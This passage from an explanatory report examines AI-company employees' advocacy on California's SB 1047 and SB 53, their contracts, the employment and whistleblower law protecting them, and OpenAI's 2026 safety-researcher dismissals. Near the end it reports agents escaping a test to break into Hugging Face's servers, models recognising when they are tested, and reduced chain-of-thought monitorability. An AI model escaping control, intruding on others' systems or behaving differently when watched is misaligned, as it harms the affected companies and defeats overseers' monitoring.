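Sherman, like the signers of the letter urging a veto, expected this liability to discourage companies from releasing open models, which could leave small businesses with few models to choose from. Llama had more than 300 million downloads by then. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year.

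In a short public reply, Wiener correctly said that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open models, but he did not address the indirect effect that Sherman predicted. To rebut Sherman, supporters would have needed to show that the liability was too small to change a company's decision.

In June the Assembly privacy committee gave way to opponents and narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies of a model that the developer controlled. Business Insider still called it a "kill switch" in late August.

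### Technical feasibility

Sherman also complained that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because industry and government were still working out how to test models for catastrophic risks. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), California members of Congress acknowledged on 19 August that amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but still saw substantial problems in its basic design.

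An early version of SB 1047 let developers avoid most duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because developers cannot test a model that does not yet exist. Assembly staff also found the exemption confusing, and the committee removed it.

Anthropic argued from its own experience against letting the state dictate the contents of safety plans. Its leaders had taken months to write the company's safety policy, and applying it to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic had also found the policy a reasonable burden over two launches, and Amodei later called the amended bill's requirements feasible for companies like his.

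The employees who wrote to Newsom in September likewise said developers could feasibly test for severe harms. A company can run useful tests of its own before the industry agrees on a standard, so the employees could be right even if Sherman was right about standards. The remaining disagreement was whether a court could fairly judge a company's tests without an agreed standard. By August the amended bill left the details of a safety plan to the developer, which weakened Sherman's objection without removing it.

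### The duties OpenAI had already accepted

Saunders and Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of opposing duties it had largely accepted voluntarily. In June, Assembly staff had written that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures developers "already claim to implement". Besides its promises to the White House and at Seoul, OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring and limiting catastrophic risks. Anthropic, a competitor with its own policy, described that framework as broadly similar in spirit to the bill's safety protocols.

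| Duty in SB 1047 | What OpenAI had already promised or published | What the bill would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Test for catastrophic risks before release | Safety evaluations, promised to the White House and set out in the Preparedness Framework | Records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests |
| Publish a safety protocol | The Preparedness Framework, and a pledge at Seoul to publish such a policy | The full text for the attorney general on request |
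| Add safeguards, and withhold a model if the risk stays unreasonable | Stronger safeguards once a model crosses set risk thresholds | A court could overrule the company's judgement |

The charge is right about the substance of the bill's main duties. Kwon himself wrote that the federal commitments "reinforced our existing practices", and he did not claim that testing was impractical. The bill went beyond OpenAI's promises mainly by letting outsiders enforce them through audits, incident reports and penalties.

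Wiener said Kwon had not criticised "a single provision" of the bill, and concluded that OpenAI appeared to accept its core duties as reasonable. But Kwon had objected to the state bodies that would enforce those duties. Silence about a requirement also does not amount to agreement with it, particularly in a letter arguing that the state should not legislate on the subject at all.

In July Anthropic gave a principled reason for resisting enforcement. It said best practice was changing so quickly that the state might lock companies into the wrong methods. A month later it judged that amendments had addressed most of this concern. OpenAI did not make Anthropic's July argument when it announced its opposition to the amended bill.

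Supporters of the bill thought voluntary promises would not last. Wiener told legislators that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or how much pressure they would face to make a profit. Amodei noted that some developers had no safety policy, and that nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs.

Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early version of an OpenAI model without the approval that internal safety rules required. He and Saunders identified the model as GPT-4. If his account is accurate, the episode is good evidence that a company's own procedures can fail. Kokotajlo told The Markup that SB 1047 would have prevented the violation or led an employee to report it promptly. This is doubtful because Assembly staff estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of the computing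 power needed to bring a model under the bill, so its testing and release rules would not have applied to GPT-4.

### Which signers contradicted their employer

Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta who signed the September statement disagreed with their employers about the merits of the bill. Friend had said that SB 1047 would do little about known risks, while the signers called it a meaningful step forward. Sherman had said that Meta would have to meet standards that did not exist, while the signers said that testing was feasible.

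OpenAI's signers opposed their employer's formal position just as clearly, but the short statement to Newsom they signed did not address Kwon's arguments about federal authority and California's economy. Lawmakers could get an insider's answer to Kwon only from Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had already left the company.

Anthropic's signers disagreed with their employer only in part. Amodei and the signers both thought that severe risks might be close and that the bill's demands were feasible. The signers differed from him most clearly in backing a bill whose whistleblower protections he had criticised two and a half weeks earlier. When Anthropic endorsed the successor bill in 2025, it criticised SB 1047 more harshly, saying that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" that bill.

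Musk endorsed the bill, so xAI staff who signed were hardly at odds with their employer. Their signatures are evidence of what they believed, but not of a willingness to defy the company.

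## Contracts and law: what protects an employee who backs a bill the employer opposes

The 37 current employees who signed the September 2024 statement against their companies' position had to consider how those companies could retaliate. Private employers in the United States can generally dismiss people "at will", meaning for any reason that no law or contract forbids. An employee who backs a bill her employer opposes is therefore protected only if a specific law or contract term applies. She also needs to know what she has already agreed to, because some of the tightest limits on AI company staff come from contracts.

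### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred former employees from criticising the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her finding that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting its existence violated the agreement. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. In two cases Vox examined, OpenAI gave the person seven days to sign.

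Many companies pay departing staff extra for signing an exit agreement, so a person who refuses loses only the extra. OpenAI instead put at risk pay that staff had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that this was "egregious and unusual".

Kokotajlo had refused to sign. In a discussion that simeon_c started on the online forum LessWrong, he wrote that the equity he was giving up was about 85 percent of what his family would otherwise have owned. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* estimated its value at about $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

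Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published leaked papers, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the provision. His signature makes his explanation harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read the provision.

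On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its exit paperwork and released people from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also binds the company, so the exception probably applied to people who had negotiated their own terms. Jason Kwon, who signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 three months later, apologised for the distress.

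If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo lost nothing in the end. His refusal was still a costly signal of his sincerity, because in April he expected to lose the money. The reversal also lifted the ban on criticism for most of the other former employees who signed the June and September letters, although their confidentiality terms still applied.

The reversal did not settle whether the agreements had been lawful. On 1 July 2024 a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, about a complaint they had filed. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm,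 lists four alleged breaches:

- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC;
- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- confidentiality about agreements that themselves broke securities rules;
- a waiver of the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure term, fine the company for each improper contract and make it tell staff about their rights. OpenAI's spokesperson had said, according to The Markup, that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. Both accounts could be true if the policy and the contracts differed. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, pursued that question by asking Altman for the revised agreements and for the number of employees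 who had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, with the company's answer to each (Grassley, 2024).

A complete victory at the SEC would have secured an employee's right to talk to regulators, but not a right to criticise the company in a letter to a governor.

### What current employees can lose

Exit agreements matter when people leave. A company has other kinds of leverage over people who stay.

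Equity usually vests in stages, and an employee who loses her job normally forfeits whatever has not yet vested. OpenAI's promise of May 2024 covered only vested units, so an employee who was dismissed could still lose the rest. New recruits were especially exposed because they had to work at OpenAI for six months before any equity vested. In December 2025, Nusca (2025) reported in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that the company had told staff it would end the rule.

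Vested shares in a private company are also hard to sell. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who held about $700,000 in shares that he could not yet sell. He had publicly called the leading AI companies overvalued and urged eligible former colleagues to cash out through tender offers, which are organised sales of private shares. A more cautious person might not want to annoy a company that helps decide who can sell and when.

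Confidentiality terms apply to both current and former staff. They do not normally stop anyone from giving an opinion on a bill, but the line between opinion and company information may be unclear. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant who had signed at least three OpenAI non-disclosure agreements thought such terms reasonable, since they left him free to use anything he learned elsewhere. Another had met many people who found the line so unclear that they said almost nothing about the company. Since 2022, a California law has allowed workers to speak about harassment and discrimination even if they signed a non-disclosure agreement, but it does not cover catastrophic risk from AI.

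Immigration status can matter more than money. Engineers on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled foreign workers, depend on an employer's sponsorship. After a dismissal, they generally have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country, so they may have to leave before anyone hears their legal claim. The 2024 letters do not record signers' immigration status, so it is unclear how many people stayed silent for this reason.

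### Political activity under California law

To see what the law adds, consider an engineer at Google DeepMind who lives and works in California. She signs a public letter, under her own name, asking the governor to approve a safety bill that Google opposes. Now suppose she also quotes an unpublished safety test result in the letter.

California's 1937 rules on employees' political activity fit her first act well. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1101*, an employer may not make or enforce any rule "forbidding or preventing employees from engaging or participating in politics", or any rule controlling their political activities. Section 1102 bars employers from threatening to fire employees to make them adopt or abandon a political course of action.

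A public letter about a bill almost certainly counts as politics. *Politics in a California Workplace* (Kelley and Torres, 2024), a guide from a law firm that represents employers, explains that the California Supreme Court's definition goes beyond parties and elections to include espousing a cause and taking some action to persuade others to accept it. An employee can sue under both sections.

Winning is harder because the employee must show that the employer acted from a political motive, and some courts also require her to identify a rule, regulation or policy. A manager's single angry decision might not qualify. Kelley and Torres describe a financial adviser who won election to a county board after his company approved his candidacy. The company then told him to choose between the two jobs and dismissed him when he refused. A federal appeals court accepted the company's explanation that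 he could not do both jobs full-time.

Google could not safely dismiss the engineer for supporting the bill, but it could cite poor performance or a reorganisation, and she would have to prove that this was not the real reason. Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester* says that an employer may discipline someone whose political activity seriously disrupts its business. A company might claim that a public letter disrupted its lobbying. That argument ought to fail, because if courts accepted it, the statute would protect only ineffective political activity.

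Signing at home in the evening would not add much protection. California also has provisions on lawful conduct outside working hours, but its courts have held that one of them, section 96(k), creates no new rights and only lets the state Labor Commissioner assert existing ones.

If she quoted the test result, Google could say that it dismissed her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, the kind of apolitical reason that defeated the financial adviser's claim. She would then have to show that this was a pretext, for example with evidence that Google had tolerated similar leaks from people who agreed with it.

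### Federal labour law

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees in most private companies, with or without a union, the right to engage in "concerted activities" for collective bargaining or "other mutual aid or protection". Two or more colleagues who act together can qualify.

In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the US Supreme Court decided that this right extends to politics that affects people as employees. Staff at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter on company property in their own time. The newsletter criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and urged readers to ask legislators to leave "right-to-work" limits on union membership requirements out of a revised state constitution. The company refused permission, and the Court ruled against it, reasoning that employees often try to improve their position through legislatures as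 well as through bargaining. But the Court added that some causes are too remotely connected to employees' interests to qualify.

The engineer clearly acted with colleagues, so her case would depend on whether her advocacy was connected to working conditions. SB 1047 and the September statement were mainly about danger to the public, which has little to do with those conditions. She could reply that the bill also protected whistleblowers, which would have changed her own terms of employment. That argument is reasonable, but it would be much stronger for a letter that discussed those protections. The June 2024 letter fits *Eastex* better because it was about contracts and retaliation.

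The Act excludes supervisors, whom it defines as people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees, or to recommend such decisions effectively. This depends on duties rather than job title, so a research lead who assigns work could be excluded while a senior scientist with no direct reports is covered. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who shape company policy. Well-known signers who led teams or held executive roles may therefore have had no rights under section 7, though few of them were contradicting a current employer.

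Quoting the test result would be risky even for employees the Act covers. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. A letter quoting an internal test result that makes a model look dangerous would resemble those leaflets unless it tied the result to the employees' own working conditions. Employers may also protect genuine business secrets.

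The engineer would have six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, and could not take the claim to court herself. If the Board found that Google had dismissed her unlawfully, it could order the company to reinstate her with back pay.

### Reports of violations

California's general whistleblower provision, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), bars retaliation against an employee who gives information to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, or who testifies before a public body holding a hearing or inquiry. Unlike the rules on politics, this protection requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of a law or regulation.

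The engineer's signature meets none of these requirements, because she has given an opinion about what the law should be and has not accused anyone of breaking existing law. Other laws protect employees who express such opinions, but whistleblower law does not. The risk she fears might be enormous and still legal, as the signers of the June letter had complained.

Her test result contains information, but it helps her only if it points to a breach of the law. If it shows that a model can explain how to make a pathogen, Google may have broken no law by training it. Section 1102.5 also does not stop an employer from acting against someone who violates trade secret confidentiality, and Google would probably call an unpublished result a trade secret. Federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret if they do so in confidence to an official or a lawyer, and solely to report or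 investigate a suspected violation of law. A letter to a newspaper asking for new legislation meets neither condition.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* contrasts California's general whistleblower rule with New York's, which also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

California's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. Damages, reinstatement and legal fees could cost a company more. The law also protects an employee whose relative is the whistleblower, which matters in an area where couples often both work in AI.

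### What SB 53 added

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, closed part of this gap. It forbids frontier developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the Act's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The Act defines frontier developers as those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The employee must have reasonable cause for her belief, and she must report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

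The version of the bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2025 banned any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stopped such reports. In response to the exit agreements, the Legislature extended the ban to contracts. The final text, which FindLaw reproduces, also forbids a company to enter into a contract that stops such reports. The ban covers only reports to the listed recipients, so a company could still ask a departing researcher to promise never to criticise it in public.

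Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death, injury or loss of property;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

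The DeepMind engineer is very probably a covered employee if she tests models for biological risk, but probably not if she builds data pipelines. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that information security staff could qualify because they protect model weights, and that courts may have to decide who is covered. The April version of SB 53 would have protected every employee. The final version also leaves out the contractors whom SB 1047 would have covered, including outside specialists whom companies hire to test their models.

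A covered employee must also judge whether the danger is big enough to count as a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack under human direction falls outside the definition, however large it is. It also worries that few people could confidently say whether a novel risk would kill 40 people or 60. The employee needs only "reasonable cause" to believe the risk exists, so she doesn't have to be right, but she will have to estimate the harm before she knows whether the law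 protects her.

Other employees have narrower protection. SB 53 made it illegal for a developer to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or for a large developer to ignore its published safety framework, so section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports either violation to an agency. Before 2026, an engineer who knew that her company had misdescribed its safety work often had no violation to report.

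Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees, give whoever files a report monthly updates, and summarise reports for officers and directors each quarter. Covered employees can sue over retaliation for damages, court orders and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Greenberg Traurig also mentions penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that figure applies to the transparency rules and that retaliation is still subject to the old $10,000 cap. The Act's structure supports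 this reading, because the whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code and the $1 million penalty is in a separate chapter.

SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer for signing or for publishing a test result. If she is a covered employee and the result gives her reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger, she can send it to the attorney general with full protection. The attorney general may then pass her report to the Legislature and the governor. The Act exempts such reports from public records requests, so her evidence could lawfully influence a bill without the public ever seeing it, but only if an official forwarded it.

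She would also need to show that SB 53 applies to her employer. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. A company can pass the computing threshold without announcing it, so an employee might know that the Act covers her even if outsiders do not.

### The federal whistleblower bill

Congress has considered a similar federal law. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). As summarised in Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would protect employees who report a security vulnerability or safety failure to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

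Including Congress would matter to employees who want to influence legislation, since SB 53 does not list legislators among the recipients of protected reports. The bill would protect the DeepMind engineer if she gave a member of Congress a test result that met its definitions, but it would still not cover her letter to the governor. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that the bill also might not protect contractors who evaluate frontier models or employees who report violations of state AI laws such as SB 53.

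The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee on the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 Legisletter showed no later action. The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) from the law firm Steptoe, dated 3 August, listed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. At that point, no federal statute specifically protected AI whistleblowers.

### A signer in London

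Google DeepMind is based in London, so some of its 19 signers may well have worked there. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Labor Code governs only employment contracts under California law. A London engineer on a British contract therefore could not rely on sections 1101 and 1102 or SB 53, even though the letter was about a California bill. The National Labor Relations Act would not protect her either.

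Britain has no direct equivalent of section 1101, but its employers cannot dismiss at will. They need a fair reason and must follow a fair procedure, though in 2024 most employees could bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim only after two years' service. That waiting period does not apply when the main reason for dismissal is the employee's political opinions. A new recruit dismissed for that reason can therefore bring a claim, but the employer can still argue that the dismissal was fair. Equality law may also protect employees, because it forbids discrimination over philosophical beliefs. In 2009 an appeal tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change and a duty to act on it could qualify. A comparable belief about AI might too, but a preference for one bill probably would not.

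Quoting the test result could improve her position, because an opinion about a bill contains too few facts to count as a protected disclosure under British whistleblowing law, while a test result may contain enough. The law covers information that tends to show that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no law has been broken. It also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, including a confidentiality clause.

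Publishing is still the hardest way to qualify for protection. She would have to reasonably believe that the information was substantially true and that disclosing it served the public interest, and she could not act for personal gain. She would normally need to have told her employer or a suitable regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. A tribunal would also ask whether publication was reasonable in all the circumstances. She could skip the earlier steps if the danger was exceptionally serious, but she would have to persuade the tribunal that a laboratory result about a model's abilities was serious enough even though no one had yet been harmed.

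## What happened to employees who spoke, and how their companies responded

No known press report describes an employer disciplining, dismissing or passing over anyone for signing the September 2024 statement on SB 1047. That is modest evidence that no company openly fired a signer for it. Reporters learned of OpenAI's dismissals of safety researchers in April 2024 and October 2026, and firing someone who had just publicly contradicted the company's lobbyists would have been at least as big a story. Such a firing would also have risked a lawsuit under California's rules on employees' political activity.

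The lack of reports is much weaker evidence that no one received a smaller penalty. A signer who missed a promotion or received fewer shares might never learn why, and anonymous signers could not complain publicly without giving up their anonymity. If the three opposing companies had quietly penalised one in twenty of the 37 current employees Tech.co reported, that would be only about two people, and outsiders could easily have missed them.

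A lack of retaliation would not show that the companies tolerate dissent. Newsom vetoed the bill 20 days after the statement appeared, so the companies had won and had little to gain from punishing anyone. Many signers had also already left their companies and could not be fired.

### Responses short of dismissal

OpenAI responded to its best-known critics of 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo, with a public rebuttal. Saunders had resigned in February, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, and Kokotajlo had left soon after. Once OpenAI had promised not to cancel vested equity, it had little left to threaten them with.

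The company also dropped the harshest terms of its exit agreements in May 2024 and set up a Safety and Security Committee the same month. VentureBeat described the committee as an attempt to meet critics' concerns on the company's own terms, since it included many existing board members. The committee did not give staff the independent route for raising concerns that the June 2024 letter requested. The changes also left unsettled how freely staff could talk to non-profit safety groups, which became the central issue in 2026.

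Companies have sometimes tolerated or even endorsed what their staff said. The newsletter writer thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the July 2026 staff letter on slowing AI development. This is weak evidence that the companies tolerate dissent, because employees who sign a letter their company supports are not dissenting.

Private pressure is harder to document because the evidence usually comes from one side. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which Jan Leike co-led. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises an interview in which Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and technical secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. He shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said human resources then gave him a formal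 warning and called his worry racist and unconstructive. Before his dismissal, he was questioned about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and fellow researcher Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI had not taken a public position on SB 1047, then about two months old, so the case is about security and confidentiality rather than legislation.

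In October 2025, Encode, a three-person policy group that had worked on SB 53, accused OpenAI of intimidation tactics (Fortune, 2025). Encode's staff did not work for OpenAI, but employees thinking of helping such a group would have had reason to notice the accusation.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, published a detailed investigation in late August. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who worked on pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data), said the investigation alarmed him. He resigned publicly on 8 September.

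Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his Wall Street Journal interview, he found the company's efforts sincere. But he concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperformed people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

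Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He had worked there for four months, and employees' first shares vested after six. He could have stayed until November, collected the first instalment and then published the same warning. Mills gave no value for the shares, but Anthropic was a listed company by late November, so Coxon could probably have sold them eventually.

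This was a costly signal, though it differed from Kokotajlo's because he had been ready to lose equity he had already earned. Coxon also still held OpenAI shares, which gave him a possible interest in damaging one of its competitors. But his post accused both companies of irresponsibility, and the industry-wide slowdown he wanted would probably have reduced the value of those shares too.

Coxon disclosed opinions and general impressions, not documents or technical secrets. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he told Mills that models now routinely recognised when someone was testing them. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. He did not report a violation that lawmakers could investigate. In the post, as translated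 in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he favoured agreements between American companies and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, but he did not endorse a particular bill.

Anthropic did not immediately comment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who led the company's alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger's case is a clearer example of tolerance than Coxon's, because Hubinger still worked there and Coxon had already left. But Amodei, the chief executive, called for slower development a few days later, so Hubinger's view was not far from his.

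### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

About three weeks after Coxon resigned, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at the company. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October.

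OpenAI said it fired the researchers for mishandling sensitive information. They disputed this but did not claim that OpenAI had fired them for backing legislation. Wang had signed a letter that summer calling for an international effort to slow AI development, presumably the one OpenAI endorsed. If so, OpenAI is unlikely to have fired her for the signature alone.

The dispute grew out of an argument about monitoring AI models. Many current models write out their reasoning, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang and others, that urged companies to preserve this ability. In 2026 some staff at AI companies discussed designs that would reason more but write less of it down. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people could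 not see.

According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, Balesni shared the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from the document. METR also hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

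On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in Wang, Korbak, Balesni and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

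#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It then told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations of its rules on handling information, but gave no specifics. On 9 October its research leaders published a note saying that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

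#### The researchers' account

Each researcher reported a different explanation from OpenAI. Korbak said the company told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced a post in which he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, which she had once been given access to for recruiting work. She said she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it immediately.

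The three researchers denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak thought OpenAI had dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted a post by Balesni saying that the company had punished them for putting safety before its short-term interests. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to The Information.

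Balesni was later less sure of the motive. He wrote that part of him hoped the cause was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

#### Weighing the two accounts

OpenAI has not publicly identified a document, a recipient or a date, so outsiders cannot check its claim. It may have good reasons, since the details could reveal the secrets it wants to protect or hurt its case in court. But it could still tell the researchers in writing what it believes they did wrong, and they say it has not.

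Their denial is equally hard to verify, because the messages that might have cleared them or proved OpenAI's case were deleted. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is a reasonable defence, but a company investigating a leak also has reason to worry when it finds them. Wang's dismissal is the hardest to explain from public information, because OpenAI's spokeswoman said the email access itself was not the problem.

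A lawsuit might settle more than an exchange of posts would. SB 53 might protect the researchers' warnings to their superiors about reduced monitoring, but probably not their conversations with METR and Greenblatt, because it does not cover reports to outside safety groups.

### The open letter and its aftermath

On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter to members of OpenAI's board and several oversight bodies, including the company's Safety and Security Committee, created in 2024. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, let outside auditors work inside the company and protect open discussion with independent safety groups. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with these aims but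 defended the dismissals.

The evidence for a chilling effect is second-hand. Korbak said colleagues had told him and the other two that they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. OpenAI said its staff openly argued about safety every day. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* recounted that in late November more than two dozen sources told Axios about the dangers of unreleased models at the two companies. The employees among them were evidently still willing to talk, but did so anonymously. They may have withheld their names because of the October dismissals, or only because of the confidentiality rules that already applied to them.

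Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, took up the case immediately. "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," he said on the day the news broke, according to Common Dreams. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that they asked him:

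- to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information;
- to explain what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal;
- to say whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups;
- to continue a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

The House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers". They also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

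The House Democrats gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. As members of the minority party, they could not force the company to respond. No reply had become public by the end of the month, though OpenAI may have answered privately.

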